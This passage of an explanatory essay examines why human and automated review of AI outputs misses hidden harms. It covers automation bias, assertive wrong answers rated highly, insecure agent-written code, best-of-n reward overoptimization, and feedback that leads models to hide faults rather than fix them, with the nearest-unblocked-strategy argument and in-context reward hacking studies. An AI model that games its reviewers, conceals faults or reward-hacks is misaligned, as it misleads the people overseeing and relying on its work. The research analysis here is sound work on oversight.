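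Neither the gorilla experiment nor the chest scan study gives the acceptance rate for comparable images without the problem. But a problem the reviewer doesn't notice can't affect the verdict, so harmful and good outputs that are otherwise alike pass equally often. Narrow attention therefore keeps the reviewer from removing the harm, but doesn't favour it over good work. The share of accepted outputs with hidden harm then rises only because the reviewer removes visible failures, as in the first resampling example.

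Visible failures can distract reviewers from hidden ones. According to the review of inattentional blindness, finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice another. This does no damage in rejection sampling, which discards the whole output. It matters more when the reviewer asks for a repair, because the request will mention only the fault the reviewer found.

### Deference to the machine

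A reviewer has reason to trust an AI system that they know is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, assuming that its answer is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check an AI's answers when they have time to do research. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online, without using AI, and estimated again.

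GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After 16 hours of research, the participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done slightly better by copying GPT-4 every time. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after trying to check it. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant defended a wrong answer by writing, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

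Seeing GPT-4's answer and searching for evidence raised the odds participants gave that answer about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong, so they accepted wrong answers somewhat less readily than right ones. But they also overruled correct answers, which roughly cancelled out what they gained by catching mistakes. In a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5, reviewing lowered the score from 75% for the model alone to 69% for people who could question it freely.

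These results may not carry over to experts, or to tasks that are easier to check. Most participants had no training in law or surgery, and a wrong answer from GPT-4 in Lojban looks much like a right one. A more encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined its transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't converse with the model. They suggest that much of the success could come from a simple strategy of answering from your own knowledge if you have it and otherwise accepting what the model says.

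Someone who reviews this way rejects every mistake they know enough to recognize and accepts the rest, almost exactly like the ideal reviewer in the resampling examples. The strategy works well while the reviewer knows things the model doesn't, but as models improve, the reviewer will recognize fewer of the models' mistakes.

### Confident writing

People are less able to tell harmful outputs from good ones when harms are rare, when their attention is narrow, or when they defer to the AI. Surface cues can be worse because they can make a harmful output look better than a good one.

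Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed five language models to write in different styles. One instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked each answer for errors. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves, with these results after leaving out refusals:

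| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the true error rates of the cautious and assertive answers could be closer than the measured rates. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

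It is less clear whether rejecting the marked answers would raise the share of errors. In an equal mixture of cautious and assertive answers, 18.6% contain an error. Rejecting the marked answers would lower that share to 14.6% if every mark fell on a real error, but would raise it slightly, to 18.7%, if the marks fell at random within each style. The crowdworkers rejected too few answers to have changed the mixture much in either direction.

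Ratings can select more strongly than rejections. When other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, their scores were positively correlated with assertiveness (0.68). Better answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors. People who rate answers this way reward a model for guessing when it lacks the information to answer.

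Models of that period changed as one would expect from such ratings. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models, which were larger or trained with human feedback, gave more correct answers and declined fewer questions. They also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering, and people checking the answers often mistook wrong ones for right ones. Size and training changed together in many of these comparisons, so human feedback is only part of the explanation.

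The trend has not continued in every later model. In 2025 OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model declined 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while answering almost as many correctly. Developers can therefore train a model to decline questions instead of answering them wrongly.

### Code that works but isn't safe or usable

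Researchers have measured hidden harm most directly in code, using security tests like those described earlier. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested AI agents on 186 features that human programmers had once written with a security hole and later repaired. The agents had to write each feature again from a description that didn't mention the hole. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was also secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working programs were vulnerable.

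One task was to write a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version runs a fake check on these so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist. A person who tested the site by logging in would not notice the flaw, though a security specialist who read the code might.

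Later agents are far better at making the feature work. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard run by a company that sells security tools, uses 200 tasks from the same benchmark. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code on 84.4% of them and secure code on 7.8%, so 91% of the working programs were vulnerable. An October 2026 talk at Open Source Summit Europe reported newer leaderboard results, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Fable 5. The best security score had risen to 29%, and about seven in ten working programs were still vulnerable. The sets of tasks differ slightly, so the trend is rough, but security has clearly lagged behind functionality.

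Even these figures may count too many programs as secure. Each security test checks for the vulnerability that the original programmers introduced, but an agent can introduce a different one. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) therefore adds an automatic scanner and separately categorizes programs that work and avoid the original vulnerability but contain a new suspected risk.

All of these studies use automated checkers in place of people, and skilled reviewers notice more than functional tests do. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. They objected to code quality as well as to faults in what the code did, so the rejection rate measures how often code that passes tests is unusable, not how often it is dangerous. It still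 shows that a person who knows the project can see many faults that the tests can't detect.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly compares how often AI reviewers accept bad and good code. Mahmud gave 12 AI models 114 pairs of circuit designs written in code, with one correct and one buggy design in each pair. The models saw one design at a time, with its specification. Across all 12 models, they accepted 4% of the buggy designs and 76% of the correct ones. Review of this kind would greatly reduce the share of buggy designs among those accepted, but it would also reject much good work.

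These reviewers had a specification to check each design against, whereas the people in the security studies had asked for a feature without mentioning security. The reviewers also missed more of the bugs that AI models had made than artificial bugs created by changing a single operation in a correct design. In Mahmud's comparison on 42 of the designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a real AI-written bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

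Users of coding agents also review actions, approving or refusing when an agent asks to run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. Approving nearly all requests is correct if nearly all are harmless, so this figure alone is little evidence about safety, which depends on how often users approve the few harmful requests. The research on rare targets and deference suggests that a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a week will miss many of the harmful ones.

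### Faults that a better reviewer could catch

Reviewers could have found the missed cancers and the timing leak. Other harms leave no sign in the output, so examining it more carefully won't reveal them.

In breast screening, radiologists miss some cancers because they overlook visible signs and others because the scan shows none. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* measured both in a Norwegian study of 1,225 women whose cancer was found at a screening. Researchers re-examined each woman's previous mammogram. In 22% of cases, it had obvious signs of cancer that the original radiologists had missed. In another 32%, the signs were slight or ambiguous. In the remaining 46%, even experts who knew the diagnosis could see no signs. A perfect reader of the earlier scans could therefore have caught at most 54% of these cancers, and probably fewer,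 because acting on every ambiguous sign would also have sent many healthy women for further tests.

The obvious cancers were false acceptances, but only the invisible ones were hidden harms. AI outputs can also cause harms that are hidden in this way, such as a diet plan that does damage that appears only after a year, or a program that is safe until someone connects it to another one. Even better reviewers can't detect these harms when they accept the output, because the evidence only comes later.

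Some harms that are invisible in the finished output still leave traces in how the system produced it. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared agents' work on programs that functioned correctly and found that agents were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the request's security risks when the program was insecure as when it was secure. Users could notice this warning sign by reading the record of the agent's work, but not by only running the program.

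## Choosing the best-looking of many candidates

With a fixed bar, the share of accepted outputs that have hidden harms on any one task stays the same no matter how many outputs the reviewer rejects first. In best-of-n sampling, the bar rises with the number of candidates because the chosen output has to look better than all the others.

Suppose that 1% of the programs an AI writes for the shop owner skip the customer login. The owner likes these programs best because customers reach their orders faster, and doesn't realize that strangers can read the orders too. If the owner accepts any program from the better-looking half, 2% of the accepted programs have this flaw, however many the owner rejects first. If the owner instead asks for n programs and keeps the best-looking one, it will be flawed whenever at least one of the n is, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. With the same AI, that is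 15% for 16 candidates and 63% for 100.

### A bell-curve example

Most hidden harms don't go with a good appearance so neatly. A milder case is one where apparent quality and hidden cost both follow bell curves and are only loosely related. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Outputs with apparent quality s then have an average hidden cost of ρs. If m(n) is the expected apparent quality of the best-looking of n candidates,

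expected hidden cost of the winner = ρ × m(n)

| Candidates | Winner's apparent quality | Hidden cost, ρ = 0.3 | Hidden cost, ρ = 0 | Hidden cost, ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

If the correlation between appearance and hidden harm is 0.3, the best-looking of 16 candidates has a hidden harm 0.53 standard deviations above average, and the best-looking of 100 is 0.75 above. Accepting any candidate that looks better than average gives a hidden harm only 0.24 above. Choosing by appearance has no effect on hidden harm if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative.

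The averages understate the increase in rare, serious harms. Suppose an output does serious damage if its hidden harm is more than two standard deviations above average. Then 2.3% of all outputs do serious damage, compared with about 6% of the best-looking outputs from sets of 16 candidates and about 10% from sets of 100.

The effect of choosing the best-looking candidate therefore depends on whether better-looking outputs tend to have more or fewer hidden harms, and the evidence on people and tests is mixed. Untidy code tends to contain more hidden bugs, so choosing the tidiest program should help. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, however, assertive answers contained more factual errors than cautious ones, and raters gave more assertive answers higher quality scores.

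As the number of candidates n grows, the winner's expected benefit rises along with its hidden harm, so the winner is not necessarily worse overall. Suppose apparent quality has a correlation of 0.6 with true benefit and 0.3 with hidden harm, and one standard deviation of harm cancels k standard deviations of benefit. The winner's expected net gain over a random output is then (0.6 − 0.3k) × m(n), where m(n) is the winner's expected lead over the average candidate in apparent quality, measured in standard deviations. Each extra candidate raises the net gain if k is below 2 and lowers it if k is above 2, in which case picking at random would be better. In neither case is an intermediate number of candidates best. For results to improve at first and then get worse, the relation between apparent quality and net value must be nonlinear.

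### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure that bend carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed the true value of a huge number of answers, and human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

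As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection but overoptimized no more than a smaller one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of data quantity.

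They did find one for the effect of selection. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the model usually gives. For best-of-n they calculated it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000. With d for the square root of KL, the gain in gold score was close to d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000.

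The formula implies that the gold score declines slowly after its peak. If the peak is at 100 candidates, 92% of the peak gain remains at 1,000 and 56% at 60,000. Overshooting the best n by a factor of ten therefore loses little, at least if the reviewer's errors resemble those of Gao's proxies.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that the expression for KL is only an upper bound. It is exact in the ideal case where no two candidates ever tie, but otherwise it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, selection can at most pick the same answer every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. For 100 candidates, the expression gives 3.6.

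### Where a human reviewer fits in

A human reviewer could serve as either the proxy or the gold score in this experiment. If the reviewer ranks the candidates directly, the reviewer's impression is the proxy and the output's real value is the gold score. The experiment then suggests that ranking more candidates will help at first but may eventually hurt.

If a reward model trained on the reviewer's choices ranks the candidates, the reviewer corresponds to the gold model. The experiment then measures only how far the reward model departs from the reviewer's opinion. A leak the reviewer never notices lowers neither score, so the gold curve could keep rising while leaks become more common. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

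People also make different mistakes from small reward models. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may really be better among ordinary answers, but a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. The shop owner misses address leaks, which occur in ordinary programs as well as strange ones. Nobody ranks 60,000 programs by hand, so people get that far into the extremes only with an automated scorer.

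### What an extreme score says about value

One way to explain the decline is to treat each score as true value plus error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether value or error accounts for a very high score depends on how often large errors occur. Extreme values are extremely rare in light-tailed distributions, such as bell curves, and much more common in heavy-tailed ones, such as that of financial returns.

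Suppose first that error is independent of true value and follows a bell curve. A very high score then probably reflects both real quality and luck. If value and error have equally wide bell curves, on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is real quality, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit as the minimum score for selection rises.

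With heavy-tailed error, an enormous score is much more likely to come from one huge mistake than from a combination of quality and luck, so the output's true value is probably ordinary. As the bar rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass falls back to that of unselected outputs, as long as true value has much lighter tails than the error. The paper's main theorem extends this problem to trained models, which can earn arbitrarily high reward under heavy-tailed error while staying very close to their original behaviour and gaining no true value.

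Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked close to a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. Light tails should have protected against overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues had still found overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true value are not independent.

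They illustrate this with an example in which true value follows a bell curve. The reviewer makes large random errors on outputs within one standard deviation of the average and judges all others perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their distribution has light tails. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that the reviewer overrated, so picking the top scorer from a very large number of outputs does no better than picking at random.

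Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyzed selection when true value has a maximum. If independent errors follow a bell curve, the chosen candidate's true value approaches the maximum as the number of candidates grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the maximum. If they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, it returns to the average.

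If the size of the reviewer's errors depends on the quality of the work, the winner can be worse than the average candidate even when the errors follow a bell curve. For example, if a reviewer judges good work consistently but bad work erratically, then with enough candidates some bad work will score higher than all the good work and win. Gui and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, the winner's quality approaches the level the reviewer judges most erratically.

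### Two competing groups

The same idea is easier to calculate when every answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two raises the chance of picking a correct answer if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, only the top scores in each group matter.

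These two facts allow four patterns. Accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, it comes at about seven. A fairly small difference in how erratically a reviewer judges bad work therefore separates a harmless procedure from a harmful one. The formula gives only the rough scale of the crossover,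 not the best number of candidates.

Yano and colleagues examined the scores that six highly ranked reward models gave to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

### When more candidates keep helping

In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define the hacking threshold as the point past which the selected output's true value falls while its score keeps rising, and they describe the same four patterns as Yano and colleagues.

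To find out which pattern applies, one can line up a system's outputs from the lowest score to the highest and plot their average true value at each point. Gui and colleagues call this the calibration curve, Q(u), where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected true value of the winner is a weighted average of the curve:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

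The weight n × u^(n−1) shifts towards the highest scores as n grows. With 64 candidates, almost half of it is on the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that top 1% therefore has little effect with ten candidates but dominates the result with several hundred. Ordinary tests of a reward model can easily miss such a fault because they average over all kinds of outputs.

Adding candidates keeps improving the results as long as the calibration curve rises all the way to the highest scores, which it always does when errors are independent and normally distributed. If the curve rises and then falls, the results may also improve and then worsen as candidates are added. In that case, the best number of candidates is the last one before the results start to worsen.

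Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, the winner's true value can switch between rising and falling at most once as the number of candidates grows. This claim is too strong. If the calibration curve is Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100/2, the winner's true value peaks at three candidates, falls until about 50 and then rises again. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the winner's true value never changes direction more often than the calibration curve does.

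*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a system with a handful of possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates some outputs that are poor but rare. With this proxy, best-of-n first raises the true reward to about 0.68, because the candidates seldom include the poor outputs, and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows to 4,096. Another proxy overrates an output that is already common, and results get worse from the start. A reviewer therefore sees a long run of good results before the decline only when the overrated outputs are rare.

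### How often it happens with real scorers

Gui and colleagues searched public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt, for declines in accuracy. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, the short Python exercises. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, it fell as soon as there was more than one candidate, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The largest of these, Nemotron-340B, has hundreds of billions of parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

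On mathematics problems, with up to 256 candidates, the researchers found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models saw both question and answer. When one model saw only the answers, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and then dropped by 6 points. A reviewer who judges work without knowing the request might show the same decline, but removing the question also changed the format of the input. When the researchers hid the question but kept the format, there was no longer a clear decline.

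Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did find clear declines on mathematics and reasoning tasks. They used up to 512 candidates and mainly one reward model, OASST, from 2023. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so with 512 candidates the selected answer was almost always wrong.

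Overoptimization is therefore common with some scorers and tasks and absent with others, at least for the numbers of candidates researchers have tried. All these experiments measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it contains harm that a human reviewer overlooked. When a wrong answer wins, only the reward model has failed to detect the error.

Iyengar shows that top-score selection can be better or worse than accepting answers above a score threshold. Accept/reject review depends on the average accuracy of everything the checker accepts, while top-score selection from many candidates depends on accuracy at the very top of the score range. Iyengar tested both on stored answers, using scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak checkers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On the graduate-level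 science questions in GPQA, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single verdict from one judge.

### A high bar compared with a large field

Rejection sampling does not always select less strongly than keeping the best of many candidates. If a reviewer's standard is so high that only one output in 16 passes on average, rejection sampling takes as much computing as generating 16 candidates and keeping the best. Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared the two methods using the same average amount of computing.

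They describe a checker by its ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every possible passing score. If a higher score always means that an answer is more likely to be correct, the curve is concave, so it never gets steeper from left to right. They proved that, in this case, more computing never makes either method less accurate, and rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of attempts. When an answer can only be right or wrong, best-of-n can overoptimize only if the curve is not concave, meaning that some higher scores go with lower accuracy.

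Rejection sampling does better than best-of-n because it adjusts the number of attempts to the quality of the answers. It stops if the first answer is excellent and keeps going after a run of poor ones. Best-of-n generates all its candidates even if the first is excellent, and it has to return one even if all of them are poor.

As the computing budget grows, the two methods reach the same accuracy. Let π be the chance that a single answer is correct, and let r be how many times more often correct answers pass than wrong ones when the bar is extremely strict. The limit for both methods is

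rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

If 30% of answers are correct and r is 10, accuracy approaches 81%. It reaches 100% only if some correct answers and no wrong ones pass a strict enough bar.

This limit depends on how the checker treats the very highest scores, whereas results with a small budget depend mostly on how it treats low and middling ones, so small-budget results are a poor guide to large-budget ones. On GSM8K, two AI judges of different sizes selected equally well from answers by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, when the budget was low, but their performance differed clearly at larger budgets. Rejection sampling initially beat best-of-n on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but the lead disappeared as the budget grew.

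Rejection sampling's advantage depends on the score tracking what people want. If apparent quality also correlates with hidden harm, rejection sampling increases that harm more than choosing the best of a batch does, because it raises apparent quality more. With a correlation of 0.3, a bar that one output in 16 clears gives an expected hidden harm of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the best of 16. For a bar that one in 100 clears, the expected harm is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best of 100. Everyday retrying until something looks acceptable is milder than both methods, because the bar is usually low and doesn't rise.

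### Hedging and pessimism

If the highest scores are untrustworthy, an obvious remedy is to stop always choosing the top-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-n instead picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the bell-curve example, this kind of hedging gains nothing. Choosing at random from the best-looking four of 16 candidates lowers the expected hidden harm from 0.53 to 0.36, but it lowers apparent quality in the same proportion, from 1.77 to 1.20. Taking the best of five candidates has almost the same effect and uses less compute. Hedging is useful when the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case by making a proxy rank answers backwards in the top 5% of scores and correctly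 everywhere else. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than taking the top-scoring answer.

Choosing λ well requires knowledge of the errors. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best λ, or the best n, from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. They suggest getting the true scores from a stronger and more expensive AI judge, which works for harms that the stronger judge can detect. A wrong guess at λ can waste the benefit of soft selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot control with 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for every type of error.

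Gui and colleagues instead limit the number of candidates. They check a sample of answers with known outcomes and, if the top scores look bad, use that sample to choose a cap. On the six combinations with bad top scores, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates, about as much as soft selection did. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was less than one point. The check cannot rule out problems that appear only with more candidates than the sample contains.

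The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues doesn't need known outcomes. It fits two bell curves to the candidates' scores, treats the group with the higher average as correct, and stops early if the other group has the wider spread and the estimated crossover has passed. This reduced the losses where accuracy had been falling. But if harmful outputs look better on average than good ones, as assertive wrong answers might, the rule treats the harmful group as correct.

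Pessimistic selection lowers the score of any output that the scorer may be misjudging. In the version by Yu and colleagues, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the answer's score. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions, then used it on other tasks as well, with these accuracies:

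| Task | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model, worked best on two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues contrast their penalty with an earlier method that keeps the selected answers as a whole close to the system's usual ones. They consider that method too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones.

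The penalty needs examples of typical outputs but no correct answers, which makes it much easier to use than HedgeTune. But it assumes that the scorer errs mainly on unusual outputs. That assumption fits a reward model scoring outputs unlike its training data better than a reviewer who overlooks a common fault. Most of the programs that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for Wu and colleagues worked but were vulnerable, so a penalty on unusual programs could count against the secure ones.

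## Retrying after the system is told why it was rejected

In rejection sampling and best-of-n, the system produces each output without information about the reviewer's objections. People who use chatbots and coding agents often say what is wrong when they ask for a new version, so the next output can depend on their objections.

Suppose a council officer asks an AI for a briefing on a new bus lane. The draft says that the lane cut journey times by 30% and recommends building three more, but it gives no source for the figure. The officer sends it back with the comment "The 30% figure is unsupported." The system might fix the problem by looking up the measurements, finding that journey times fell by only 4%, and withdrawing the recommendation. Or it might keep the recommendation and change "by 30%" to "substantially", or cite a real 200-page transport study that doesn't contain the figure.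 Both changes respond to the comment, and an officer with ten minutes to review the new draft might well accept either. The council would then be worse off than with the first draft, where the officer could at least see that the figure had no source.

### Why acceptance means less after feedback

With feedback, each draft depends on the previous draft and on the reviewer's comment. The hidden-harm share can therefore rise or fall from one attempt to the next, whereas resampling keeps it constant on a given task.

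In the earlier task, 60% of outputs are good, 35% have a visible failure and 5% carry a hidden harm, so the reviewer catches 35 of every 40 bad outputs. Suppose that after a comment, 70% of new drafts are real repairs, 20% keep the fault but no longer show the sign the reviewer objected to, and 10% are still visibly faulty. The reviewer is as careful as before but now catches only 10 of every 30 bad drafts, because the comment revealed what the reviewer was checking for. Of the 90 drafts that pass, 20 carry a hidden harm, or 22%, compared with 7.7% for a fresh draw.

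Feedback can also lower the share of accepted drafts that carry a hidden harm. In this example, redrawing without feedback gives 12 good drafts for every hidden harm, so feedback is safer if it produces more than 12 repairs for every concealment. If 95% of new drafts were repairs and 3% were concealments, only 3.1% of the accepted drafts would carry a hidden harm.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much feedback makes a retry resemble the previous attempt. Small code models wrote short Python functions, and automated tests served as the reviewer. After a failure, some runs repeated the request. Others also showed the model its failed program, with either a bare notice that it was wrong or the details of a failed test. When the model saw its failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when it didn't. With up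 to eight retries, the smallest model solved 74.9% of the exercises without seeing its failures and 68.8% with full feedback. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test details added no measurable benefit over the bare notice.

Verma calls this anchoring. An anchored retry keeps whatever the reviewer didn't mention, including harms they couldn't see. If a program both crashes and leaks addresses, a fresh program might do neither, but a light edit that fixes the crash will probably keep the leak. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports a similar effect from existing code in a project. Agents received identical tasks alongside either secure or insecure code, and the insecure code led them to write similar vulnerabilities. They often recognized these flaws when asked to review their own work.

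### The nearest unblocked strategy

Anchoring doesn't require a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described a related problem in systems with goals in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. If such a system ranks plan X highest and people forbid X, it may next choose the plan most like X that the ban doesn't cover.

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it starts looking for a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs, and it considers paying people to do so. After they block that and an advertising campaign for heroin, the AI goes back to telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. But its goal hasn't changed, and when it becomes more capable, it finds another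 option that nobody has forbidden.

The argument assumes that the system searches for whatever best meets some criterion, and that forbidding one option doesn't change the criterion. It also assumes that the forbidden option has too many near-equivalents for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loophole because every move can be listed. Finally, the system must lack a full specification of what people value. A chess program has one for its domain, since the rules define a win, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches.

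A commenter named Paul objected that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky replied that systems built to seek approval would probably end up searching this way too, once someone worked out the details.

A language model revising a briefing may not fit the argument's assumptions. The model can interpret the officer's comment, whereas the programmers' penalty only rules out certain actions. A model that has learned what people usually mean by "unsupported" may respond by finding the source. So experiments are needed to determine whether models repair the fault or only remove the sign of it.

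### Reward hacking within a conversation

In-context reward hacking is reward hacking that develops during a conversation or task, without any change to the model's parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the first copy then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times. People with a humanities background scored the essays with the same rubric, and each person saw only one version of each essay.

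The AI judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human ratings levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the gap was smaller and the human ratings improved in later rounds.

A fresh copy of the judge, which saw an essay but not the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the essays hadn't become good at fooling GPT-3.5 in general. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Sharing the author's conversation history seems to have distorted the judge's scores.

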